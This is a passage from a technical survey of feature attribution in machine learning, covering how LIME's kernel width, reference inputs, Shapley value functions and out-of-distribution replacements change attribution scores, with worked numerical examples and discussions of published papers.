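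Lin and colleagues argue for this narrow limit and check it numerically, but they do not prove it. A short argument proves it. The linear model through those d + 1 points makes errors only on inputs with two or more features missing, and the best fit cannot have a larger total weighted error than that model. The best fit's squared error on an input with one missing feature is therefore at most a constant times the ratio of the weight for two missing features to the weight for one. That ratio goes to zero as σ does.

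Consider a model with three features, all present:

f = 1.5·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃

The output is 3.5. Removing z₁ lowers it by 1.5, and removing either z₂ or z₃ lowers it by 2 because their product becomes zero. z₂ adds 2 in the half of the sets that contain z₃ and nothing in the other half, so its Banzhaf value is 1. The table gives these limits and two widths between them, using all eight lists and no other settings.

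| Kernel width | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ → 0 (leave-one-out) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| σ = 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| σ → ∞ (Banzhaf) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The top feature changes at a width of about 0.36. The image default of 0.25 gives a width of 0.25 if read as σ but 0.5 if read as σ², so the two readings produce different top features. The score of z₁ also moves away from 1.5, although z₁ is not part of any interaction. The weights make the presence of one feature correlate with the presence of the others, so the score of z₁ includes a small part of the product that the linear model cannot represent.

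Adding features that the model ignores can change the scores of the other features, even when the width stays the same. With 17 such features added and σ = 0.25, the scores of the original three become (1.50, 1.14, 1.14), and z₁ moves from last place to first. This happens because the distance depends on the share of features present. A random sample usually leaves out about half of the 20 features, so hardly any samples are close to the original input.

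Lin and colleagues computed the absolute gap between LIME and Banzhaf values for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features and found it close to zero at every default width. An absolute gap makes the agreement look closer than it is, because Banzhaf coefficients themselves shrink as features are added. But in the example, with 20 features and σ² = 0.25, z₂ still scores 1.04, close to its Banzhaf value of 1. An attribution described as local may therefore mostly reflect how the model behaves on pictures with half their regions missing, which can look nothing like its training data.

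### Tables of numbers

For tables, LIME draws altered rows from a normal distribution fitted to the training data and weights them by their straight-line distance from the row it is explaining. The samples are therefore centred on the average row. Suppose every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weight is exp(−D²/σ²). Multiplying the two bell curves shows that the weighted samples follow a normal distribution with

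centre = x · 2/(2 + σ²)

variance = σ²/(2 + σ²)

In their appendix, Han and colleagues use Stein's lemma to show that a linear fit to normally distributed inputs returns the average gradient over those inputs. With enough samples and no regularization penalty, LIME for tables is therefore SmoothGrad computed at the wrong point, somewhere between the row being explained and the average row.

The displacement can be large. Let the model be f = x₁² with 16 features, and take a row with x₁ = 2, where the true slope is 4. With σ² = 0.75·√16 = 3, LIME gives x₁ a score of 1.6. With σ = 0.75, the score is 3.12. Setting σ, rather than σ², to 3 lowers the score to 0.73. Each score is a correct average slope for some group of rows, but only the group for σ = 0.75 is mostly near the row in question.

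### Eight methods as local approximations

LIME is unusual in showing its neighbourhood to the user. Seven other methods also have a neighbourhood in Han and colleagues' framework of local approximations. The table lists each method's altered inputs and what its linear model g has to match.

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | outputs |
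| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | slopes |
| Gradient | x plus normal noise, in the limit of no noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by a random fraction from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | x scaled by a fraction approaching 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley kernel | outputs |
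| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that adds noise to them instead of removing them. On average, it gives the same attributions as SmoothGrad, even though C-LIME fits the model's outputs and SmoothGrad fits its gradients.

KernelSHAP shows how loosely the word "local" applies here. Its weight for a list with k of d features present is proportional to

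(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, lists with one, two and three features present get weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. A nearly empty input counts as much as a nearly complete one, so no ordinary distance from x could produce these weights, and there is no width to tune.

Occlusion fits the framework even more loosely. Han and colleagues have g match the drop in output instead of the output itself, which makes occlusion an instance of the framework more or less by definition.

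The framework leads to the theorem mentioned earlier, that every attribution must be wrong by at least a certain amount somewhere. The proof starts with any linear model g and the input where it differs most from f. It uses the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The worst error of g on this line is its worst error anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best linear model.

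This proof holds for any type of model and for continuous or discrete inputs, regardless of how good g is in its own neighbourhood. In the recipe example, the gradient at 3 cups of flour and 1 egg corresponds to the rule "batches = eggs". For amounts from 0 to 4 of each ingredient, the best linear rule, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, is wrong by at most 1 batch, but the gradient's rule is wrong by 4 batches for a cook with 4 eggs and no flour.

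The theorem is weak because it is so general. It concerns the worst error rather than the average one, and the input that produces that error may be absurd or far from x. The theorem rules out calling an attribution the best without specifying a neighbourhood, but it does not show that two sensible neighbourhoods must conflict.

Han and colleagues illustrate this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method scored lowest, which should change the output only slightly if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. Each way of altering the features defines a neighbourhood of inputs, and the methods that use a similar neighbourhood do best on that test.

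Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method by whether it returns the weights of f when f is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the noise-based methods for continuous data and the removal-based ones for binary data. However, the test is decisive only for users who want rates of change. The methods that fail it are the right ones for working out how much capital came from each investment in the earlier example.

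The other argument against removal on continuous data is stronger. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 both at the input and with the feature set to zero, so a removal method gives the feature a score of zero even though the slope at x = 1 is −π.

Methods fall outside the framework for different reasons. Some, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use backward rules that can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs, so the scores can't be an approximation of the function alone. However, ε-LRP fits the framework on networks where it equals gradient × input. Methods that keep only the size of each derivative can't recover a negative weight. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM because, they argue, the maps do not depend on the model. That seems too strong for Grad-CAM, which is a weighted sum of the network's hidden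 activity, although Grad-CAM does not fit any function of the input.

### How much real attributions move

Gaudel and colleagues used three kernel widths to explain one prediction on a wine dataset by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and at 0.1 every score was zero. For two inputs from this dataset, they also measured R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear model reproduces. It did not exceed 60% at any width.

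The zeros differ from the narrow limit above for two reasons. One is that too few samples lie close to the row. With 16 standardised features and σ = 0.1, the average weight of a sample is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, even for a row with every feature at its mean. Almost all the weight therefore falls on the row itself, and a single point doesn't determine a slope.

The other reason is that LIME by default adds a ridge penalty to the fit, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues point out that a narrow kernel makes the weighted errors so small that the penalty dominates. In the three-feature example at σ = 0.1, a penalty of 1 reduces the scores from (1.5, 2, 2) to about (0.04, 0.06, 0.06) when each of the eight lists is used once. With a thousand lists spread evenly over the eight patterns, the scores would be (1.19, 1.59, 1.59). The number of samples therefore changes the size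 of the scores even without sampling noise.

Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty because it is meant for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise. Dropping it is sensible but doesn't supply the missing samples.

The wine example is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because a random forest's output is piecewise constant. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so zeros would be the correct answer for a small enough neighbourhood. But LIME returned zeros because it had too little data nearby, and it would do the same on a smooth model with a nonzero gradient.

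Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, raise a different objection. Their example is a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative or zero, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive:

f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ otherwise

For a row with x₆ below zero, they hold that x₃ should score zero, and they argue that neither Shapley values nor LIME reliably gives that result. The size of LIME's error depends on the width. In the tabular setting above, the score of x₃ is a₃ times the share of weighted samples in which x₆ is positive. If x₆ = −1, the score is 30% of a₃ at σ² = 3 and 5% at σ = 0.75.

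Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. A score for x₃ is misleading for a user who wants to know what drives the prediction while x₆ stays where it is, but it is a fair warning if x₆ could easily turn positive. Amoukou and Brunel's principle gives a feature a score only if it influences the output or depends statistically on a feature that does. They apply this principle within the region where the row lies, which already amounts to choosing a neighbourhood.

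### Proposed remedies

Ordinary LIME samples first and applies the distance afterwards, so a narrow kernel can leave it with nothing to fit. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues instead draw samples at the intended distance and weight them equally. For a table, they add normal noise of standard deviation σ to the row. For an image, they fade each region part of the way to black, by a random amount up to σ. As σ shrinks, the scores approach the gradient instead of collapsing.

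The best evidence for this comes from simple models whose important features are known. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, S-LIME's top features included 100% of the important features, while LIME's included 52%. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 100% and 88%. For decision trees, the two methods did about equally well on both datasets.

Gaudel and colleagues also report a better R² on most of the smooth models, such as 0.84 against 0.55 for the image network AlexNet. That comparison is less informative, because the two methods fit different altered inputs, and a smooth function is easier to approximate over a small continuous neighbourhood. For tables, S-LIME is essentially C-LIME, so it gains its accuracy by measuring what SmoothGrad measures. It also can't handle text, because a word can't be partly present.

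*OptiLIME* chooses the kernel width automatically. The user sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and a search finds the largest width that reaches it. The reasoning is that a wider kernel gives more stable scores from one run to the next, because more samples carry substantial weight, while a narrower one gives a closer fit.

Visani and colleagues support the trade-off with a toy model that has a single feature, where R² fell steadily as the width grew and stability rose. With many features the pattern may not hold. Gaudel and colleagues found no steady relation between R² and width on the wine data, and very narrow kernels fitted worst. (They kept LIME's standard design.)

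OptiLIME also gives each person a different width. In a model of the risk of death based on 79 clinical measurements, an extra year of age added 3.56 points of risk for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. Part of that difference could come from the neighbourhoods, since the search chose a smaller one for the younger person. The two scores are slopes over different ranges of change, so a doctor can't compare them directly. Using one width for everyone is also a problem, because the best width can differ between inputs. On a deep network for time series, Gaudel and colleagues found that the width with the best R² varied from 0.0001 to 0.02 among three inputs.

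Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, take another approach and make the scores less sensitive to the width. They combine the LIME fit with a prior guess μ₀, which might come from another attribution method or from explanations of similar inputs. With one standardised feature and n samples of equal weight w, the result is

score = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · β

Here β is the unpenalised LIME coefficient, λ is how much the user trusts the guess, and α is how closely a linear model is expected to fit. Zhao and colleagues measure robustness by drawing pairs of widths at random from a plausible range, dividing the change in the scores by the change in width, and taking the median. They report that BayLIME is more robust than LIME by this measure.

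Much of that improvement comes from the prior guess, as the formula shows. Let α = 1, n = 1,000 and λ = 100. If the average weight is 0.1, the prior guess and the fit count equally. If a narrower kernel reduces the average weight to 0.001, the guess supplies 99% of the score, so the samples, and therefore the kernel width, hardly affect the result.

This can still be worthwhile if the guess is good. Zhao and colleagues report that their scores were also more faithful than those of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM in tests that involved deleting and inserting features and finding planted triggers. But if μ₀ comes from another attribution method, it depends on that method's neighbourhood, and the blended scores may not correspond to any single question. Without prior knowledge, BayLIME sets μ₀ to zero, and the formula becomes the ridge penalty that Visani and colleagues advise against, though with a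 strength estimated from the data.

### Which distance to use

All these remedies adjust the size of the neighbourhood but not its shape, which depends on the distance measure. Zhao and colleagues quote Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, which calls the choice of neighbourhood a "very big and unsolved problem".

In tabular data, which inputs count as close can depend on the units. Compare a loan applicant with two altered copies, one who earns $1,000 more and one who is 30 years older. If income is measured in dollars and age in years, the copies are at distances of 1,000 and 30, so the older one is closer to the applicant. If income is measured in thousands of dollars, the distances are 1 and 30, so the one who earns more is closer. The plain gradient also depends on units, even though it uses no kernel. Its score for income is a thousand times larger when income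 is measured in thousands of dollars than when it is measured in dollars.

Raw units make sense when all the features share the same unit, as pixels do, or when the unit measures something the user cares about, such as the effort needed to make a change. Otherwise, people usually divide each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are $20,000 and 12 years, the copies are at distances of 0.05 and 2.5, which is closer to common sense. But the result then depends on who is in the dataset, and income counts twice if the table includes both monthly and annual salary.

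The Mahalanobis distance deals with the double counting:

D² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together in the data. A change that goes against the usual pattern, such as a person being taller but weighing less, counts as longer than one that follows it. Changing the units doesn't affect the distance. The measure works poorly when two columns are near-duplicates, because a tiny difference between them counts as an enormous distance, even if the model ignores one of them.

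For images, the simplest measure is the straight-line distance between pixel values. It needs no second model, anyone can reproduce it, and it suits questions about camera noise, which affects pixels separately. But it is too sensitive to small shifts, as is top-k overlap when comparing two attribution maps. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel produces ten times the distance that changing every pixel by a tenth of the range does.

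A perceptual distance, such as one minus the structural similarity index, is meant to match human judgment. People tend to read an attribution as a statement about "pictures like this one", and a perceptual distance comes closer to what they mean by that. But the network may respond to a faint texture that nobody can see, so that pictures with and without the texture are perceptually almost identical but get different outputs. A linear model fitted over such a neighbourhood can describe the network badly, even very close to x.

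Measuring distance between hidden-layer activations avoids that mismatch, because two inputs are then close when the network represents them similarly. Late layers are especially useful because, in a typical classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant, so inputs that are close in that layer must also have similar logits.

A hidden-layer distance depends on the network's weights, not only on the function it computes. If one neuron in a ReLU network has its incoming weights and bias multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights divided by 10, the network still computes the same function, but any difference in that neuron's activity becomes ten times as large. LIME with this distance could therefore lose implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. LIME has this property as long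 as its distance uses only the inputs.

Users can't choose the best distance by comparing R², because each distance determines the inputs on which R² is computed. A hidden-layer distance could get a higher R² simply by selecting inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The choice has to depend on the claim the user wants to make. For advice to a loan applicant, the relevant neighbours are profiles the applicant could reach, so distance should reflect the effort of each change. For a camera that has to work in poor light, the relevant neighbours are noisy and dim versions of the photograph. A hidden-layer distance fits questions about which inputs this network treats as similar.

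Once the neighbourhood is fixed, the linear model can be tested on altered inputs that were not used to fit it. Han and colleagues know of no implementation of LIME that holds out inputs for this test, although doing so is standard practice in the rest of machine learning. Even with this test, if two distances both suit the claim and fit well but give different top features, the user has no basis for naming either feature as the most important.

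## What counts as an absent feature

A model that takes 20 numbers cannot run on 19, so to measure what one feature contributes, a method has to replace its value with another. The score depends on both the original value and the replacement. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all leave the replacement to the user or to a software default. Gradient × input and ε-LRP have no such setting, but in effect they treat zero as absent. Only methods that measure the effect of small changes, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, need no value to represent an absent feature.

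### Choosing a reference input

Sarpong and Commey list the usual references: all zeros, the dataset average, a row drawn from the training data, or something specific to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and all-zero word vectors for text. They add that most networks have a reference whose output is near zero, and using it makes the scores add up to roughly the prediction.

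Requiring an output of zero doesn't determine the reference, because several inputs can meet that requirement. In the recipe example, Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0) gave attributions of (0, 1) at 3 cups of flour and 1 egg. A cook with two eggs and no flour can't make any batches either, so (0, 2) is an equally eligible reference. The line from (0, 2) to (3, 1) has points (3α, 2 − α). Flour is the scarcer ingredient on the first half of the line and egg on the second, so the average derivatives are ½ and ½. Multiplying them by the changes in flour and egg, 3 and −1, gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5).

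Both attributions add up to 1, the full output, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. The egg's score is positive in one and negative in the other because this cook has one egg more than the first reference and one fewer than the second. Shapley values also change, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5).

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the distances and the accumulated gradients as separate parts of Integrated Gradients. In the recipe, the new reference changed the distances from (3, 1) to (3, −1) and the average gradients from (0, 1) to (½, ½), so rescaling the old scores can't recover the new ones.

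A feature that equals its reference value always scores zero. Integrated Gradients therefore ignores black pixels with a black reference, as gradient × input does, and grey pixels with a grey one. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, treat each reference as a different notion of a missing pixel. They consider both constant colours and references drawn from a distribution. Averaging the attribution over many references prevents any single colour from always scoring zero.

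Averaging attributions over several references can give a different result from using the average reference. If (0, 0) and (0, 2) have equal weight, the averaged attribution for the recipe is (0.75, 0.25). Using their midpoint, (0, 1), as the reference gives (1, 0), because this cook has the same number of eggs as there are in the reference.

### Replacements drawn from the data

Methods for computing Shapley values usually average over replacements too, but they differ in which replacements they include. In the formulas below, x_S is the explained row's values for the features in S, and X is a random row of the data.

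interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Interventional values use the marginal sampling described earlier, which fills in the absent features from random rows. Conditional values fill them in only from rows that match x_S.

Suppose two features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and the model is f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. The interventional scores are simply β₁x₁ and β₂x₂. With conditional sampling, knowing x₁ also changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to ρx₁, so x₁ gets credit for that change when it comes first. Averaging over both orders gives

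score₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

score₂ = β₂x₂ − ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The difference is easiest to see when the model ignores x₂. The table uses f = 3x₁ and ρ = 0.8.

| Row (x₁, x₂) | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| (1, −1) | (3, 0) | (4.2, −1.2) |

In the first row, x₂ gets 40% of the credit even though changing it would not affect the output. In the second row, x₂ = −1 suggests a low x₁, so x₂ gets a negative score and x₁ gets more than the whole output to offset it.

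### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each value function is right for some purposes. Interventional values describe the model, so a feature that the model ignores scores zero, as the Dummy axiom requires. Conditional values also describe the relationships in the data and violate this axiom.

Chen and colleagues show the violation on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. Adding body mass index to the list of features also lowered the relative importance of the other four, although the model had not changed.

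Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help to detect bias, since a model that leaves out a sensitive characteristic can still depend on it through related columns. But conditional values give some credit to almost anything correlated with a feature the model uses, so such a score is a reason to investigate. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find the related columns.

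They argue for interventional values using the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result follows almost directly from the formula. For a linear model, setting feature i to its mean μᵢ changes the output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking could do better at any step. The experiment shows that interventional values predict how the model's output changes when features are set to their means, but not what would happen to a real applicant, for whom a higher income might also change several other columns.

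The case for conditional values comes from biology, where a researcher choosing genes to test in the laboratory doesn't care which gene in a correlated group a model happens to use. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, and both did better than a random order.

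In this case, though, researchers can change the model instead of the value function. Chen and colleagues found that an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, also spread the credit over them, even under interventional values. Biologists already prefer the elastic net for this kind of work.

Conditional values are also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as their main disadvantage, because they require estimating how the absent features depend on the present ones. With 20 continuous features, probably no other row in the data matches even a few of them exactly. Researchers therefore fit a second model to the data, such as a normal distribution or a neural network, and any error in that model affects the attribution.

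*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that one analysis covers both the model and the feature dependencies. The formulas above are already split this way. The first term is the interventional score, and the second comes only from the correlation. If both terms were reported, a user could see that x₂'s score of 1.2 in the first row comes entirely from its correlation with x₁.

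### Adding a constant to every input

A fixed reference such as zero can mean something different when the same data is recorded differently. Suppose a model predicts that a shop sells 2 ice creams for every degree Celsius above freezing. On a day at 20 °C, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives temperature a score of 40. If the shop switches to kelvins and adjusts the model to match, the predictions stay the same but the score becomes 2 · 293.15 = 586.3, because zero now means absolute zero instead of freezing.

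Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this into a test for neural networks. They add a constant vector m to every input and correct the constant term b, or bias, of each neuron in the first layer:

x₂ = x₁ + m

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

The neuron's total input is then

wᵀx₂ + b₂ = wᵀx₁ + wᵀm + b₁ − wᵀm = wᵀx₁ + b₁

Everything after the first layer is therefore identical, as are the outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues hold that a reliable attribution should also be identical, a requirement they call input invariance.

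Their network had three layers of 1,024 neurons and classified the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 98.3% accuracy. In one test they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so values ranged from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. The table shows the results for methods that use a reference, explicitly or implicitly. Deep Taylor decomposition is a propagation method that needs a reference point for each neuron. It matches LRP when that point is zero, while the PatternAttribution version estimates the point from how the data vary.

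| Method | 1 subtracted from every pixel | Checkerboard or cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero reference | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | same | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero point (LRP) | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution | same | same |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. The black reference passed with the first shift because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which fell by 1 along with all the other pixel values. It failed with the checkerboard because that pattern shifted pixels by different amounts, while the reference remained a uniform colour.

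The cat was a deliberate attack. For a digit image x with gradient g, they chose

m = s/g − x

where s is a hand-drawn cat and the division is pixel by pixel. Gradient × input for the shifted image is then (x + m) · g = s, so the map shows a cat. They limited each pixel's shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and a cat still appeared in the maps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

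*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison is unfair because the black reference moved with the data and the zero reference did not. When the zero reference moved by the same amount, the Integrated Gradients map stayed the same after a uniform shift. This must hold for any shift m, including the cat, because moving both x and x′ by m keeps the difference between them the same. The second network also has the same gradient at each point on the shifted line as the first has at the corresponding point on the original line.

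The objection is correct for Integrated Gradients. If the reference stays at zero, the second network gives the same scores as the first network would with a reference of −m, so the test compares two references. After the shift of −1, for example, zero stands for white, the colour of the strokes in MNIST. The second reference in the recipe works the same way. A cook who records eggs as the number above or below two, and leaves the reference at zero, gets scores of (1.5, −0.5).

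But this defence doesn't help gradient × input, which has no reference to move. It also assumes that the user knows what zero means in data someone else prepared. Kindermans and colleagues warn that a person would notice a cat in an attribution map for an image but might not notice a similar distortion in an attribution for audio or text. They note that normalising the data would have cancelled the shift and protected many of the methods, but they don't consider this a general solution because other transformations could still cause trouble.

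The plain gradient passes the test but still depends on the units, as it did for income. If the ice cream model uses degrees Fahrenheit, the gradient falls from 2 to 1.11, while Integrated Gradients still gives 40 as long as the reference becomes 32 °F. The Integrated Gradients scores stay the same when the input, the reference and the model all change together, a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls affine scale invariance.

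### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a carefully chosen replacement can produce an input that the model has never learned to handle. Marginal sampling can pair one person's height with another's weight, and occlusion puts grey squares in photographs. The usual criticism is that we then can't tell whether the output fell because the feature mattered or because the altered input was unusual. Tests that score an attribution by removing features have the same problem.

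Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this complaint too weak. They argue that, for any one trained model, replacing the feature is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that training data don't determine how a network behaves on inputs unlike any it has seen. Its output on such inputs depends heavily on its random initial weights and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the model has learned, but a score computed from these inputs partly reflects those weights and settings.

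One example is BERT, a language model, trained here to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, the method replaces it with the placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words. Each score is the output for the word minus the output for the placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment training. If "good" gets 0.9 and the placeholder gets 0.5, the score for "good" is 0.4. If another training run gives the placeholder 0.95, the score is −0.05, even if both runs learned the same thing about "good".

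Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. They took a smaller fall to mean that the altered text was more like the text the model was trained on.

The placeholder and a mask that stops the network from attending to the removed words worked best. Replacing word vectors with zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text, was up to 10.45 points worse than the placeholder for BERT on movie reviews. Averaging over plausible substitute words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

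That last result is surprising because plausible substitutes should look more like ordinary text than a row of placeholders does. Accuracy may be a poor measure here, because a substitute can introduce false evidence. If "dull" replaces "moving" in a review, for example, the model may fail to predict the original label because it has classified the new sentence correctly.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete inputs. For every example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

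This training also gives absence a clearer meaning. Each incomplete copy keeps its label even when the words that decided it are gone, so the model learns how likely each label is given the remaining words. A well-trained model's output is therefore close to the conditional value function, without a second model of the data.

Hase and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all influence of the random starting weights. It also requires retraining, so it can't explain a model already in use. The retrained network may give nearly the same predictions on complete texts, but its attributions describe that network, not the original model.

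### Replacing parts of a flood image

In some data, no replacement is neutral because every value means something. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. They trained and tested it on about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. Water usually returns a weak signal and looks dark, so replacing a patch with the darkest value in the image can make the patch look like water.

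They tried five replacements. Each score is the average fall in the predicted probability of water over the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the replaced patch.

| Replacement for a patch | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the channel | mostly positive everywhere, higher for background than for water |
| Average background value | positive or negative for water, depending on the image |
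| One random value based on the surrounding pixels | similar to the average background value |
| A patch from another image | similar, with more contrast between water and background |
| The same pixels in random order | highest along shorelines and narrow rivers |

Replacing a feature with the lowest value effectively treats "absent" as "flooded", so the method measures the effect of turning dry ground into water. Replacing it with the background average treats "absent" as "dry". The random replacements gave similar maps to the background average because most pixels in the dataset are background. Shuffling preserves a patch's brightness but destroys its shape, so it tests whether the network depends on continuous boundaries.

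The background average could also reverse the sign of a patch's score. In some images with a lot of water, replacing a patch of water lowered the network's confidence about the remaining water, and in others it raised it. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that removing a bright, rough patch can make the rest of the water stand out more. They sorted the images into groups partly by these scores, so the groups show that both signs occur but are weak evidence that the type of scene determines the sign. A negative score doesn't mean that the network ignores a patch when labeling it, because the calculation leaves that patch out.

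Patch size also mattered. Patches of 128 × 128 pixels had larger scores than patches of 8 × 8, but they often covered both a river and its banks, and a single score can't separate the two.

Schlegel and Hänsch checked the maps by deleting the highest-scoring regions first and measuring how quickly the network stopped detecting water. Maps made with the lowest value as the replacement did poorly, since the network still found most of the water after many of their highest-scoring regions were deleted. No replacement was best for every group of images. Deleting regions for the check also meant replacing them with something, and when Schlegel and Hänsch tried random noise, the network labelled the noisy patches as water regardless of what the patches had shown before.

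### Using only real data

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose avoiding artificial inputs. They define an attribution as valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset with the same distribution as the training data. By this definition, the standard versions of LIME and SHAP are invalid because both run the model on artificial inputs.

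Their method, DFAX, needs a dataset and the model's predicted class for each row. The score of feature i is

DFAXᵢ = p(xᵢ | predicted class) − p(xᵢ | all other classes)

where each p estimates how common values near xᵢ are among the rows in question. If a loan model rejects an applicant with an income of $20,000, income scores highly if such incomes are common among rejected applicants and rare among the others. The dataset provides the comparison, so DFAX needs no reference input.

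Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images by masking features in order of their scores. A good ranking should make the predicted probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. The average was 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the best of the other methods and 0.57 for a random ranking. When they restored the features in the same order, where a higher average is better, the results were 0.77, 0.66 and 0.58 respectively.

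These tests masked features with random values from a normal distribution, which creates the kind of artificial input that the definition rules out. Li and Ting reply that the rule applies to building an attribution, not to testing one. But if a model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant to an explanation, it is hard to see why that behaviour should decide which explanation is best.

DFAX also uses no information about the model beyond its predictions on the dataset, so two models that give the same predictions there get identical attributions, even if they use different features. If f = 3x₁ classifies rows by whether its output is positive, and x₂ is correlated with x₁, DFAX would generally give x₂ some credit, as conditional Shapley values do. Li and Ting mention that replacing the predictions with the true labels would explain the classes in the data without any model, which makes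 DFAX an extreme case of being true to the data. That may suit a biologist looking for marker genes, but the loan applicant can't use it to find out whether changing one column would change the decision.

DFAX examines one feature at a time, so it can miss interactions completely. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model assigns class A when they have the same sign and class B otherwise. Each value of x₁ is then equally common in both classes, as is each value of x₂, so DFAX gives both features a score of zero even though together they determine the class.

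The method still depends on a distance, because someone has to decide which range of values counts as near xᵢ. Li and Ting tuned the width of this range separately for each dataset, using the same two masking tests on other rows. For the main version of DFAX, the chosen settings correspond to widths from about 0.007 to 22 standard deviations.

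## How propagation rules depend on the network's layers

Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients need only a model's outputs or gradients, so they give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. This property is called implementation invariance. Propagation methods pass scores from neuron to neuron, so their results can also depend on how the network computes its output.

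### Two networks for one recipe

For amounts that are not negative, both of these small networks compute the recipe function min(x₁, x₂):

A: relu(x₁) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

B: relu(x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁)

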